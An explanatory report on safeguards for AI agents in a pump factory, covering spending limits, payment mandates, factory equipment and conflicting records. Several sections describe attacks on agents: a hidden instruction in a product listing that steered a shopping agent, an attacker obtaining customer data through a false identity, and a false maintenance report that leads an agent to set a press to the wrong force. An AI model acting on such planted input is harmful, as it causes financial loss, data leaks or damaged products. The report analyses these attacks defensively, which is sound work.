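Separation of duties means that no one can complete a sensitive transaction alone. David Clark and David Wilson made this a central principle of commercial computer security in a 1987 paper. They observed that military systems mainly protected secrets, whereas companies were more concerned with preventing fraud and error. In a purchase, one person might authorise the order, another record the delivery and a third approve the payment. An employee who invents an order then needs a colleague's help to get it paid.

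The pump maker could let its purchasing agent place orders but give it no access to goods receipts, supplier bank details or payments. A warehouse worker would count each delivery, and the finance department would release the money. An attacker who controlled the agent could still order unnecessary seals, but could not record a false delivery or send the payment to another account.

Companies can also divide duties among agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest giving separate roles to agents that plan, read and act, and requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes. Dividing duties works only if the agents have separate credentials. If the purchasing and payment agents log in with the same account, an attacker who takes over one can act as both.

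Agents that rely on the same documents can share the same error, as Flowr's models can. A reviewing agent would be more useful if it worked from different evidence, such as past prices or a warehouse count. Ian Pay, who heads data analytics and technology at ICAEW, recommends segregation of duties for agents but warns against simply copying the way companies manage employees.

### Why spending limits must be cumulative

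Ten orders of $24,000 each stay within the pump maker's $25,000 limit per order but cost $240,000 in total. The company therefore also needs a limit on total spending, such as $60,000 a day. The third order in a day would then go to a human buyer because it would raise the total to $72,000.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example of an agent that makes three purchases of $90. Each is under the limit of $100 per purchase, but their $270 total exceeds the daily limit of $250. A check applied to one purchase at a time cannot detect this, however accurate it is.

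Kurady and colleagues also describe cases in which a value changes after the check. Suppose the pump maker's agent orders 600 seals at $38 each, for $22,800. The supplier then confirms the order at $46 a seal, and the agent updates the total to $27,600. Unless the system checks the limit again, the agent can exceed it without placing a new order.

Even a cumulative limit can fail if two orders arrive at once. Suppose the agent has spent $36,000 of its $60,000 limit and submits two orders for $20,000 each. If the system checks both before recording either, each seems to fit within the remaining $24,000, so both are approved and the total reaches $76,000. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, prevents this by checking the budget and reserving the money in a single step.

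*AESP* also uses rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. If the pump maker's daily limit reset at midnight, the agent could spend $60,000 just before midnight and another $60,000 just after. Without a monthly limit, spending $60,000 a day would add up to $1.2 million over 20 working days.

#### A simulation with 50 purchasing agents

A company with several agents needs a limit that covers all of them. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each with a limit of $50,000 per order and a cap on how often it could buy. The company was willing to risk losing $250,000 in a trading day. At one point, news of a price rise made all the agents more likely to buy at the same time.

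Although no agent broke its own limit, the potential loss exceeded $250,000 in all 300 runs with only the individual limits, and averaged 2.4 times that amount. The limits were enough for ten agents, but with 1,000 agents the potential loss was 48 times what the company would accept.

A shared budget kept the loss within the $250,000 limit in every run. The budget counted only the part of an order's value that the company might not recover. The company could recover 75% on average, but the system charged 52% of each order's value to the budget, enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases. This allowed orders worth up to about $481,000 in total ($250,000 ÷ 0.52). Their average loss would be 25% of that, or about $120,000, which matches the simulated result of 48% of the limit.

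Mohammadi also simulated an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders. The individual limits let the full amount through, while the shared budget let through $459,000. An emergency stop triggered by losses was less effective than the budget. When detection was delayed, losses reached 2.2 times the limit because the agents had already committed the money.

The shared budget also blocked legitimate purchases and let through only 14% of the orders that followed the price news. Some of the blocked orders would have been sensible, since buying before a price rise can save money. An attacker might also use up the budget with bogus orders so that urgent ones have to wait for a person.

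The budget's safety depends on the simulation's estimates of how much money the pump maker can recover. If most of the orders went to one supplier that has gone bankrupt, the losses may be much larger than estimated. The pump maker could avoid some of this uncertainty by counting the full price of every order against the budget, but it would reach its limit sooner.

### Valid payments that the user did not want

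The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced, records a user's consent in signed digital documents called mandates. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) tested a version in which an intent mandate states what the user wants, a cart mandate lists the items and price, and a payment mandate authorises the payment. The signatures show who approved each mandate and whether anyone changed it afterwards. The current AP2 specification uses checkout and payment mandates, which can also serve as evidence in disputes.

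Debi and colleagues built a shopping system with four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials without an attack, it ranked suitable shoes first. When the researchers hid an instruction in one product's description, the system ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the user's requirements, such as a preferred brand. The mandates remained valid because the attack affected the choice of product before anyone signed them.

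In a second attack, a malicious user tried to get other customers' data. The system disclosed it in two of ten trials and partially attempted to retrieve it in three more. Two disclosures in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. In this case the system had information on who owned the data, but its agents sometimes accepted a false identity the attacker gave in the conversation.

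The shoe experiment used a single product request and an older model, so it is weak evidence of how often newer agents would fail. It measured which product the system ranked first, not how many people bought it. The researchers tested the mode in which the user approves the cart before paying, so an attentive user could have rejected the wrong shoes.

AP2 also has a mode for purchases when the user is not present. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that the two modes differ in when authorisation happens and who signs. For purchases made in the user's absence, the user gives the agent a broader mandate in advance, and the final mandate must be linked to it. The limits in the earlier mandate matter much more in this mode because the user does not review the cart.

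A company could use such a mandate to let its agent buy up to 400 seals at no more than $40 each. This would block a purchase from a supplier that invented a shortage and charged $46. But a hidden instruction could still lead the agent to pay $40 a seal when another supplier offered the same seals for $35. The company would then lose $2,000 on an order of 400 seals, even though the order's signatures were valid.

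## Agents connected to factory equipment

The pump maker's purchasing agent can look up the production schedule, but it cannot operate a machine. Companies may connect other agents more closely to the factory floor, for example to plan maintenance or adjust machine settings. Factory machines depend on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment.

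Many machines run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that repeats one cycle while the machine is on. In each cycle, according to *PLCBench* (2026), it reads the sensors, works out the next commands from its control logic and the operator's settings, and sends them to the motors and valves. The pump maker has a press that pushes shaft seals into pump housings. Its PLC reads a force sensor and stops the press when the reading reaches the setting, 4.0 kilonewtons (kN). Anyone who can change the setting or falsify the sensor reading can change what the press does without changing the control program.

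### How factory security differs from office security

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* covers the special performance, reliability and safety requirements of systems that control physical equipment. The first difference from office computing is the need for availability. An office can usually disconnect a suspicious computer and manage without it for a day, but disconnecting a controller stops its machine, and some processes, such as heating a chemical, can be dangerous to interrupt halfway.

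Factory equipment also has stricter timing requirements. A programmable logic controller (PLC) often completes a cycle in milliseconds, and a correct command can do damage if it arrives late. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025, warns that AI systems may be too slow for such equipment. How much this matters depends on the industry and on whether the AI helps control the process.

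Mistakes with factory equipment can also injure people. A spending limit caps the cost of a bad purchase, but money can't undo an injury such as a crushed hand. Factories therefore have separate safety systems, such as a light barrier that stops a press when someone reaches into it.

Factory equipment can stay in service for decades, and its owners rarely update it because an update can mean stopping production and retesting the machine. Many older controllers do not check who sent a command. CISA and its partners say old equipment also often lacks standard data formats and computing power. Connecting an agent may then require extra software to translate the data, which gives attackers another possible entry point.

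### The Purdue model

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe how factory and business systems fit together. It arranges them in levels, from the sensors on a machine up to the company's office network. The AI uses in this table come from the December 2025 guidance:

| Level | Example at the pump maker | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | The force sensor on the press | Supplying data to train models or detect deviations |
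| 1: local controllers | The PLC that runs the press | Small predictive models, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | The screen where an operator sets the force | Detecting early signs of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | The MES and the database of past sensor readings | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | The ERP system and email | Improving business processes and analysing plant data, including with language models and AI agents |

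CISA and its partners place predictive models, which learn from numerical data, mostly at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the factory.

The purchasing agent runs at level 4 but already queries the MES at level 3. It can also affect lower-level equipment that it isn't connected to. If it moves a delivery date in the ERP system, the MES may reschedule the press. Some equipment now has built-in AI that needs the internet, so a device on the factory floor may bypass the levels above it and communicate directly with its vendor.

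### Reading, recommending and writing

What an agent can do to a machine depends on its degree of connection:

- Reading: the agent receives plant data, such as force readings and fault codes. It can leak this data, and an attacker may be able to use the same connection to get into the factory network.
- Recommending: the agent proposes a new force for the press, and a person decides whether to use it.
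- Writing: the agent sends the new setting to the machine itself.

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a research design that gives agents write access to equipment. A digital twin, a software model that tracks the equipment's current state, reports events to the agents. The agents reply with commands in a fixed format, and other software carries them out on the machines. The fixed format keeps out garbled commands, but a correctly formatted command that specifies the wrong force would still get through.

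CISA and its partners recommend that companies put an AI system's suggestions through their existing change management process, in which staff review and record changes to equipment. They are more cautious about systems that directly influence the control of equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

A company can also give an agent write access by accident. For example, the maintenance agent might only draft work orders, but the MES might automatically load the settings from every approved order into the PLC. The supervisor's approval is then the only check on the settings the agent sends to the press. If the supervisor approves everything, the agent effectively controls the force. Least privilege therefore has to cover what other systems do with the agent's output as well as the agent's own permissions.

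### From a false maintenance note to a wrong setting

An attacker could use the pump maker's maintenance agent to damage products without breaking into the factory network:

1. The attacker takes over the email account of a contractor that services the press, and sends a report saying that the force sensor reads 25% too high.
2. The agent works out a correction. If the report were true, a reading of 5.0 kN would mean an actual force of 4.0 kN (5.0 ÷ 1.25). The agent drafts a work order to raise the setting from 4.0 to 5.0 kN.
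3. A supervisor approves the work order because it cites a report from a familiar contractor.
4. A technician enters the new setting.
5. The sensor was accurate all along, so the press now applies a quarter more force than it should and distorts the seals.
6. The company ships the pumps, and some of them leak.

The agent's arithmetic is correct, and everyone who handles the work order is authorized to do so. The report contains a false statement but no hidden instructions, so a filter for such instructions would not catch it. An attacker could also hide an instruction in the report, which often worked in tests by Watson and colleagues.

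The pump maker could stop the error at any of these points:

| Point | Safeguard | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The report arrives | Call the contractor on a known number | Staff skip the call for routine reports |
| The agent drafts the work order | Require a second source, such as a calibration record | Someone copied the record from the same report |
| The supervisor reviews it | Show the original report and the size of the change | The supervisor trusts the contractor |
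| The technician changes the setting | Test the sensor with a separate force gauge first | The technician is in a hurry |
| The PLC receives the setting | Reject anything above 4.5 kN | A smaller false correction stays under the limit |
| The pump is finished | Test every pump for leaks | The seal fails only after months of use |

The force gauge is the strongest of these checks because it measures the press directly, so a false document cannot affect the result. CISA and its partners similarly recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors, and even their own senses. The limit in the PLC is weaker, but nobody has to remember to use it. Neither the agent nor a work order must be able to change that limit.

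### The December 2025 guidance

The agencies wrote this voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water, but most of it applies equally well to a pump factory. It contains advice but no tests of how well the measures work.

#### Data leaving the plant

CISA and its partners prefer that the factory push data to the AI system, so the system never needs standing access to the factory network. At the pump maker, the MES could copy force readings to the business network every minute, and the agent would query only that copy. If the link physically carried data in only one direction, an attacker who controlled the agent could steal the readings but could not use that link to reach the press.

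Stolen factory data can help an attacker plan a more precise attack. The agencies prioritize protecting engineering data such as network diagrams and control logic, which stay useful to attackers for a long time. Temperature and pressure readings are usually short-lived, but a model trained on them may retain some of the information. The agencies therefore advise companies to find out where their data is stored and whether vendors can train models on it.

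#### Vendors

A company may bring AI onto its factory floor simply by buying a new machine. The agencies recommend contracts that require vendors to disclose a product's AI features and where its models run. Vendors should also report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. Buyers should ask whether the equipment can work without a constant internet connection, and should keep the ability to turn AI features off.

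These terms would help the pump maker only if it could negotiate them. A small manufacturer buying one press has much less influence over a vendor than a national power company does.

#### Human responsibility

The agencies state that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of the equipment and the people around it. They recommend recording an AI system's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. Operators should also keep practising manual work, since people who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails.

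False alarms make human oversight harder. The agencies advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose the pump maker has 200 machines and two will fail next month. A system that detects both failures but wrongly flags 5% of the other 198 will produce about 12 alarms, about ten of them false. Staff who investigate ten healthy machines may start to ignore the alarms.

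The guidance includes a fictional plan for predicting generator failures 30 days ahead, with a target of 25% less downtime. The only risk the plan lists is replacing equipment too early, but a missed fault could cost far more if the generator then fails without warning.

#### Fallback states

CISA and its partners want operators to set thresholds at which a process reverts to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI system, and keep a record of a known good state to restore. The pump maker's record would need to include an approved force setting from before the false report. If its fallback kept the most recent setting, switching off the agent would leave the press at 5.0 kN.

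#### Safety decisions

The agencies warn most firmly that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They argue that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can give operators plausible but false information. They are more open to AI in other kinds of control, but recommend limiting its use when no person is involved.

The difficulty is deciding which settings affect safety. The pump maker may treat the force on a seal as a quality issue, but a pump that carries scalding water could burn someone if its seal is distorted. The company would have to classify each setting by what could happen if it were wrong, including after the product leaves the factory.

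### A language model controlling two heaters

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tested language models on two process control tasks. The first was to plan a recovery from a fault. Each of 180 randomly generated diagrams showed a system's possible states and the permitted moves between them, and the model had to find a route from the faulty state to normal operation. If a check found a forbidden move, the model could try again up to five times.

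GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route every time when allowed extra attempts. GPT-4o's first answer was valid in 80–100% of cases, depending on the size of the diagram. A small Llama model solved only 30% of the largest diagrams, even with extra attempts. A conventional search program would solve all of them almost instantly, so the experiment supports checking a model's plans more than it supports using a model to make them.

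The second task used two small laboratory heaters. A fan constantly cooled one of them, and the model had to keep their average temperature at a target. Vyas and Mercangöz compared it with a PID controller, a standard industrial method that sets the power by a formula:

power = *K*₁*e* + *K*₂∫*e* d*t* + *K*₃ d*e*/d*t*

Here *e* is the gap between the target and the actual temperature. The three terms depend on the current gap, the gap accumulated over time and how fast the gap is changing. Engineers choose the constants *K*₁, *K*₂ and *K*₃ to suit the equipment.

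| Test | Average error with PID | Average error with the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Real heaters, GPT-3.5 | 0.76 | 1.03 |
| Simulated heaters, GPT-3.5 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Simulated heaters, GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.82 |

GPT-3.5's error was about 35% higher than the other method's on the real heaters and three times as high in the simulation, although the paper's abstract calls the two methods similar. Each decision on the real heaters took 34 seconds on average and up to 73 seconds. The heaters kept running on the previous command while the model worked, so its temperature readings were out of date by the time it answered. The simulation avoided this by pausing the heaters during each decision.

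The models also made physics mistakes. In one case, a model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. In another test, it predicted a temperature of 309.5 kelvin after 30 seconds, when the correct calculation gave 306.2.

Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The heaters were also much simpler and slower than most factory equipment, with a single target to maintain. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest using language models first for advice on non-critical matters, and still consider PID the best choice where a fast response matters.

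### A language model protecting a water tank

Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, had a second model check the language model's proposals before accepting them. They used recorded data from SWaT, an experimental water treatment plant for security research, and concentrated on the level of one tank:

1. A forecasting model, Google's TimesFM, predicts the water level over the next 24 time steps.
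2. If the forecast exceeds 1,000 mm, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposes three ways to drain the tank.
3. The system rejects impossible proposals and calculates how each of the others would change the forecast.
4. It chooses the proposal with the lowest predicted peak, or does nothing if none of them helps.

The calculation in the third step is

new level at step *t* = forecast level + *μ* × min(*t* + 1, *δ*)

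where *μ* is the change in level per step, *δ* is the number of steps for which the drain stays open, and *t* starts at 0. Draining 50 mm per step for ten steps would lower the forecast by 50 mm at the first step and by 500 mm from the tenth step onwards.

The researchers ran 15 trials in which they altered the recorded readings to imitate a sudden rise, a slow drift or a noisy sensor. They repeated the trials with two older types of forecasting model, LSTM and TCN:

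| Forecasting model | Trials with a predicted breach of 1,000 mm | Breaches prevented |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 8 | 5 |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 |
| TCN | 6 | 2 |

Gopali and colleagues rank TimesFM first because it prevented the most breaches. But it prevented five of eight, while the LSTM version prevented every breach it predicted. Both comparisons are weak evidence about real water levels, because a breach counted as "prevented" when the formula brought the forecast below 1,000 mm, and nobody tested this by draining a tank or simulating the plant.

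The language model sometimes proposed adding water to a tank that was about to overflow. The system blocked these proposals, which is a good reason to check commands outside the model. A simple rule against adding water would also have blocked them.

The proposed actions also seem unrealistic. The dataset has about 15,000 readings over four hours, or roughly one per second. If each step is one reading, the fastest permitted drain of 60 mm per step would lower the water level by a metre in 17 seconds. The system needed 1.5–2.5 seconds per decision, which may be fast enough for many tanks but is far too slow for the press.

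The slow drift and the noise represented faulty or corrupted sensors. In a real plant, the water might not have risen in those cases, and the system would have drained the tank because of a false reading. The forecasting model cannot prevent this, since it relies on the same sensor. A second water-level sensor would be more useful, as the force gauge is at the press.

### The Jaguar Land Rover stoppage

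Attackers can stop a factory without reaching its machines. In 2025, attackers posing as internal staff tricked employees of the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) into giving up their passwords, according to The Next Web's *Russian hackers were behind the Jaguar Land Rover attack*. The attackers then moved through the company's IT networks, and production stopped on 1 September.

JLR first responded to its cyber incident by shutting down all its global systems, and began restarting its factories on 8 October (JLR, 2025). The recovery work described in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* included invoicing, supplier payments and parts logistics. A factory with working machines may still be unable to operate without these functions.

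Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) normally made about 5,000 vehicles a week, according to The Star's *Inside the US$2.5bil cyberattack that shut down Jaguar Land Rover* (2026), so a five-week stoppage meant roughly 25,000 fewer vehicles. Production did not return to normal until mid-November, and JLR (2026) reported that revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 39% lower than a year earlier.

The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that assesses cyber incidents, estimated that the cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the British economy £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6–2.1 billion. More than 5,000 other organisations suffered losses or disruption, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025) reports that most of the cost came from lost production at JLR and its suppliers.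 The centre did not know whether the attack had affected JLR's operational technology.

JLR's own accounts give a narrower figure of £196 million for the incident's direct costs from July to September. Its annual profit before tax and exceptional items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million, which JLR (2026) blames on US tariffs, competition in China and the planned end of older Jaguar models as well as the incident.

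The published accounts describe no role for an AI agent. The case shows how much a stoppage can cost, but not how likely an agent is to cause one.

A similar shutdown occurred in December 2026 at LG Energy Solution, a South Korean battery maker. The company detected a cyberattack and switched off its networks as a precaution, which halted production worldwide. Seven of its 15 plants had restarted by the next day, according to *Battery giant LG Energy Solution restarts some factories after cyberattack halts production* (Antoniuk, 2026). The company's investigation had so far found no evidence that the attackers had controlled factory equipment.

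Both companies switched off their own systems to contain an attack. An agent that connects the office to the factory could make such a shutdown more disruptive. If the pump maker's MES could get its schedule only from an agent, the company would have to stop the press whenever it disconnected the agent. Keeping a way for planners to enter the schedule by hand would let the company disconnect the agent as soon as it suspects a problem and continue making pumps.

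## Which record counts as the source of truth

A technician at the press can check a doubtful report with a force gauge, but an agent that orders seals usually has only the company's records to rely on, and those records often disagree.

### System of record, source of truth and master data

A company can designate several systems of record, each authoritative for different data. The pump maker has designated the ERP system for orders, stock and delivery times; the warehouse system for shelf locations; and the MES for production work.

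A source of truth is the record that people or programs treat as correct, whether or not anyone designated it. "Single source of truth" usually refers to a designated system, which hides the difference between the record a company has chosen and the one its staff use.

Master data consists of the descriptions of suppliers, parts and customers that many transactions reuse. For a shaft seal, it includes the part number, the unit of measure, the approved suppliers and the usual delivery time. An order for 400 seals is a transaction, and the stock figure is a running total of transactions, so neither is master data.

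A mistake in master data affects every order that uses that data. Suppose someone changes the seal's unit from "piece" to "box of ten" and leaves the price at $38. The agent's next order for 400 would be for 400 boxes, or 4,000 seals, but the ERP system would still value it at $15,200, which is under the agent's limit.

### The spreadsheet that everyone uses

The pump maker's ERP system lists a delivery time of 10 days for shaft seals. Last spring the supplier moved production to another plant, and the seals now take 16 days. A planner asked for a correction, got no answer, and typed the new figure into a spreadsheet of "real" delivery times. Buyers and supervisors now open that spreadsheet before they order anything, so it has become the source of truth even though the ERP system is still the system of record.

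This works as long as people do the ordering. An agent connected only to the ERP system would reorder when stock falls to 250 seals. The factory uses 20 a day, so it would run out after 12.5 days and have no seals for the 3.5 days until the delivery arrived. With the true delivery time of 16 days, the reorder level would be 20 × 16 + 50 = 370 seals.

Connecting the agent to the spreadsheet would fix the seal order but create a security problem. Anyone who can open the file may be able to change a delivery time, perhaps without leaving a trace. Washington (2018), in *Single Version of the Truth*, lists such private spreadsheets among the reasons companies have several versions of the same facts, for example sales figures kept in both a spreadsheet and the finance database.

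### Why records disagree

Suppose the ERP system shows 400 seals in stock, while a worker who counted them yesterday recorded 260. Each of the common causes of conflict could produce these two numbers:

| Cause | What happened | Seals the factory can use | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | After the count, 160 seals arrived and workers used 20 | 400 | Nothing |
| Different definitions | The ERP figure includes 140 seals awaiting inspection, and the count does not | 260 until the inspection | Check whether 260 will last |
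| Mismatched identities | The ERP system lists two types of seal under one part number, and the worker counted one type | 260 of that type | Separate the part numbers |
| Entry error | The worker copied the figure for a different seal from the next line of the count sheet | 400 | Correct the count |
| Deliberate falsification | The supplier sent 140 seals fewer than its delivery note stated, and the warehouse system copied the note | 260 | Correct the ERP figure and dispute $5,320 of the invoice |

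Mismatched units cause similar trouble, as when one record counts boxes and another counts seals.

The two numbers don't really conflict if each correctly answers a different question. This is true of the delay, since the count was right when the worker made it, and of the seals awaiting inspection. It is partly true of the mixed-up part number, where both totals are correct but the ERP system describes 140 seals incorrectly. Only the entry error and the falsified delivery note put a wrong number into the records.

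An agent can't tell from the two numbers alone why they differ. It would also need to know when the worker counted, which shelves and types of seal the count covered, and where the ERP figure came from. Researchers who check shop records take care over the same details. In *Evaluating Count Prioritization Procedures for Improving Inventory Accuracy in Retail Stores*, a study of the German drugstore chain dm, DeHoratius, Holzapfel and colleagues (2023) had students count items soon after opening and before the day's deliveries, and adjusted the results for anything sold in the meantime.

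#### How common each cause is

The best breakdown of causes comes from public websites, not company records. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, compared 55 sites that published stock market data and 38 that published flight times, using data from 2011. They then looked for the cause of each disagreement in a small sample:

| Cause | Stock market data | Flight data |
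|---|---|---|
| Different definitions | 46% | 33% |
| Mismatched identities | 6% | None |
| Out-of-date data | 34% | 11% |
| Wrong unit | One case | None |
| Apparently plain error | 11% | 56% |

Some flight sites, for example, gave the time a plane left the gate as its departure time, while others gave the time it took off. The percentages are rough because the sample had only 25 items from each field, including the five with the most conflicting values. They also have no separate category for lies, which would probably have looked like errors.

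A single outdated source can create many conflicts. Li and colleagues compared stock market sites, one of which had not updated its data for five weeks. When they left that site out, the share of items on which all the sites agreed rose from 17% to 37%.

*Truth Discovery to Resolve Object Conflicts in Linked Data* (2015) reports that an even larger share of conflicts were only apparent in six sets of linked data, a format for publishing connected facts on the web. In 32% of conflicts, several values were correct, as when a part has two approved suppliers. In another 43%, the sources gave the same fact in a different form or with different precision, such as "12 March" and "mid-March". Out-of-date values accounted for 13% and plain errors for 12%. A factory's records would have a different mix, but an agent that treats every mismatch as an error will probably waste much of its effort on values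 that aren't wrong.

### How often stock records are wrong

An inventory record typically contains an item's stock number, location, quantity and condition. *An Analysis of the Effect of Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2016) notes that an error in any of these can make the record inaccurate. Most research covers only the quantity.

In the best-known study, *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2008), DeHoratius and Raman examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found 65% of them inaccurate. Differences between product categories explained 26.4% of the variation in error, while differences between stores explained only 2.7%. Regular audits reduced errors, and a complex store environment increased them. The average gap between recorded and actual stock was five units, or 35% of the stock on the shelf, according to *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva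 and colleagues, 2025).

Rekik and colleagues found nearly the same error rate in 11 British grocery stores. Of 139,828 records, 64.7% were wrong, with 39.4% showing too much stock and 25.3% too little. The average error among the wrong records was about six units in either direction. Errors were larger for perishable goods and for items that the stores held in large quantities or restocked often.

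Other retailers had more accurate records. At dm, DeHoratius and colleagues counted about 500 items in each of ten stores and found that 31% of the records were wrong, ranging from 19% to 45% depending on the store. *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems* (Kang and Gershwin, 2004) reports that, on average, the records in one global retailer's stores were exactly right for 51% of items and within five units of the true count for 76%.

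These rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. Glock, Syntetos and Rekik (2025), in *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies*, reviewed 37 papers and interviewed 25 retail executives, and found little agreement on how to measure accuracy. A shop that sells hundreds of cans of beans may not care about a difference of five, but a strict right-or-wrong measure counts it the same as an empty shelf. The papers used accuracy measures 47 times, and only nine of those uses showed whether the record was too high or too low, which matters a great deal to a buyer.

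#### What this means for a factory

The pump maker shouldn't assume that 65% of its records are wrong, because a factory has no shoppers to steal goods or leave them on the wrong shelf. But a factory needs more accurate records than a shop does, because one missing part can hold up a whole product. *Inventory inaccuracy in material requirements planning implementation* supports an American industry society's rule of thumb that 95% of a manufacturer's inventory records must be correct for computerised materials planning to be worthwhile.

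Even if 95% of records are correct, all 20 records for a pump with 20 kinds of part will be correct only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), assuming errors are independent. Many of those errors would be too small to stop production, and reserve stock would cover others.

#### How small errors stop orders

Kang and Gershwin explain how an automatic ordering system can fail because of losses that it does not record. The system updates its stock figure with a simple sum:

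new record = old record + deliveries − recorded sales

Real stock also falls when someone steals, breaks or misplaces an item. The record therefore drifts above the real stock, and each order goes out a little later than it should. If the gap grows larger than the reorder level, the shelf empties while the record still shows more than that level. Nobody can buy the item, so the record stops falling and the system never orders again.

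In Kang and Gershwin's simulation, a shop sold about ten units a day, waited three days for deliveries and ordered 50 at a time. Without losses, it failed to meet 0.5% of a year's demand. When unseen losses equalled just 1% of demand, it failed to meet 17%, and when they reached 2.4%, it failed to meet more than half. A 1% loss is realistic for shops, as a European survey they cite put unexplained losses at about 1% of retail sales. The simulated shop made no corrections during the year, so the results show the danger of leaving errors uncorrected more than the harm errors usually cause.

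At the pump maker, workers might throw away damaged seals without recording them. If they discard one for every 100 they fit, about 50 seals a year go missing, as many as the company keeps in reserve.

The conflict between 400 and 260 seals would cause trouble much sooner. If only 260 exist and the agent uses the ERP figure, it will reorder when the record reaches 250 and the real stock is 110. Those seals last 5.5 days and the official delivery time is 10 days, so production stops for 4.5 days. If 400 exist and the agent uses the count, it orders about a week too early, which ties up $15,200 for that time but doesn't stop production.

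Overstated stock was also the costly error in the grocery study. Rekik and colleagues had one store count all its stock and compared its sales with those of a similar store. Sales rose by about 11% over the next two months, entirely from items whose records had shown too much stock. A comparison of two stores is weak evidence for the exact figure, but the increase fits Kang and Gershwin's explanation.

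### The argument for a single source of truth

Companies often respond to conflicting records by trying to create a single source of truth. McKinsey's *Getting your data house in order*, for instance, recommends removing duplicate stores of data and assigning a single "golden source". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Departments that need the same fact should use the same value.
2. Records that people keep separately drift apart.
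3. A company can keep one record accurate more easily than several.
4. Each fact has one correct value.
5. The company should therefore designate one record for each fact and have every other system take its value from there.

Using the same value prevents obvious waste. If the production planner's stock count is 400 seals and the purchasing agent's is 260, the agent may order seals that the planner does not need. O'Reilly's *Maximizing the Use of Your Data* adds that a single version helps a company reconcile figures and gives it a starting point for new analyses. But a shared value can still be wrong. If both use 400 when the factory has only 260, their figures will match and the error may go unnoticed until the seals run out.

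Separate records come to disagree over time, as the planner's spreadsheet and the neglected stock market site illustrate. Removing copies prevents this, but it doesn't keep a record consistent with what is actually on the shelf. All the shops above had that problem, even though each had a computerised stock record.

It is less certain that one record is easier to keep accurate. A company can concentrate its checks and training on one record and make a single owner responsible for it. But people usually discover an error by comparing the record with something else, such as a count. If the pump maker treated the ERP figure as the only legitimate one, it might dismiss the count of 260 as a mistake. Corrections can also introduce errors. Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study in which about 80% of discrepancies came from the procedures for correcting discrepancies.

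Even respected sources make mistakes. Li and colleagues compared five popular financial sites with the values that most of them agreed on. Google Finance matched 94% of the time and Bloomberg 83%, possibly because Bloomberg defined some of its statistics differently.

That possibility also casts doubt on the idea that each fact has one correct value. A precise question, such as how many undamaged seals were on shelf 12 at 8 a.m., has one correct answer. But 400 and 260 can both be correct answers to a vaguer question, such as "How many seals do we have?" The argument therefore supports designating one record for each precisely defined fact, but not using one number for every purpose.

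### The case for several versions

IBM describes an insurance company where two departments reported "monthly" new business. Marketing used calendar months, while the actuaries used fixed four-week periods and subtracted recent cancellations. Both totals were valid, but they differed by up to 30% for some products, which caused repeated debates.

In a 2017 *Harvard Business Review* article, Leandro DalleMule and Thomas Davenport proposed a way to accommodate such differences. According to a summary in Perjons's *Data Strategy*, a company should keep one authoritative copy of crucial data, such as supplier and product details, and let departments derive their own versions from it. In their example, marketing and finance both report on advertising spending, but marketing wants to know how effective the advertisements were, while finance wants to know when the company paid the invoices.

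DalleMule and Davenport accept a single source but reject the idea that everyone should use it in the same form. They warn that departments' versions must diverge from it only in a controlled way. At the pump maker, the ERP system could record each seal's status once. Finance would then value all 400 seals at $15,200, and production would plan with the 260 that have passed inspection. Both departments could trace the difference to the 140 seals that have not passed. The planner's spreadsheet does not diverge in a controlled way, because nobody can derive its 16 days from the 10 in the ERP system.

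This approach takes more work. TDAN, a trade publication on data management, argues that everyone with the same specific need should get the same data and understand it the same way, but admits that supporting several versions requires more complex descriptions of the data. Those descriptions matter more to an agent than to an employee. A production planner knows from experience that "stock" means inspected seals, but an agent that finds two fields with similar names needs a written definition, or it may plan production with seals that later fail inspection.

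### One source is also one target

A single source of truth makes an attacker's work easier. Someone who changes the seal supplier's bank account or delivery time in the ERP system changes it for every agent and employee who relies on that system. Nobody will notice a conflict, because the company has removed the records that might have contradicted the change.

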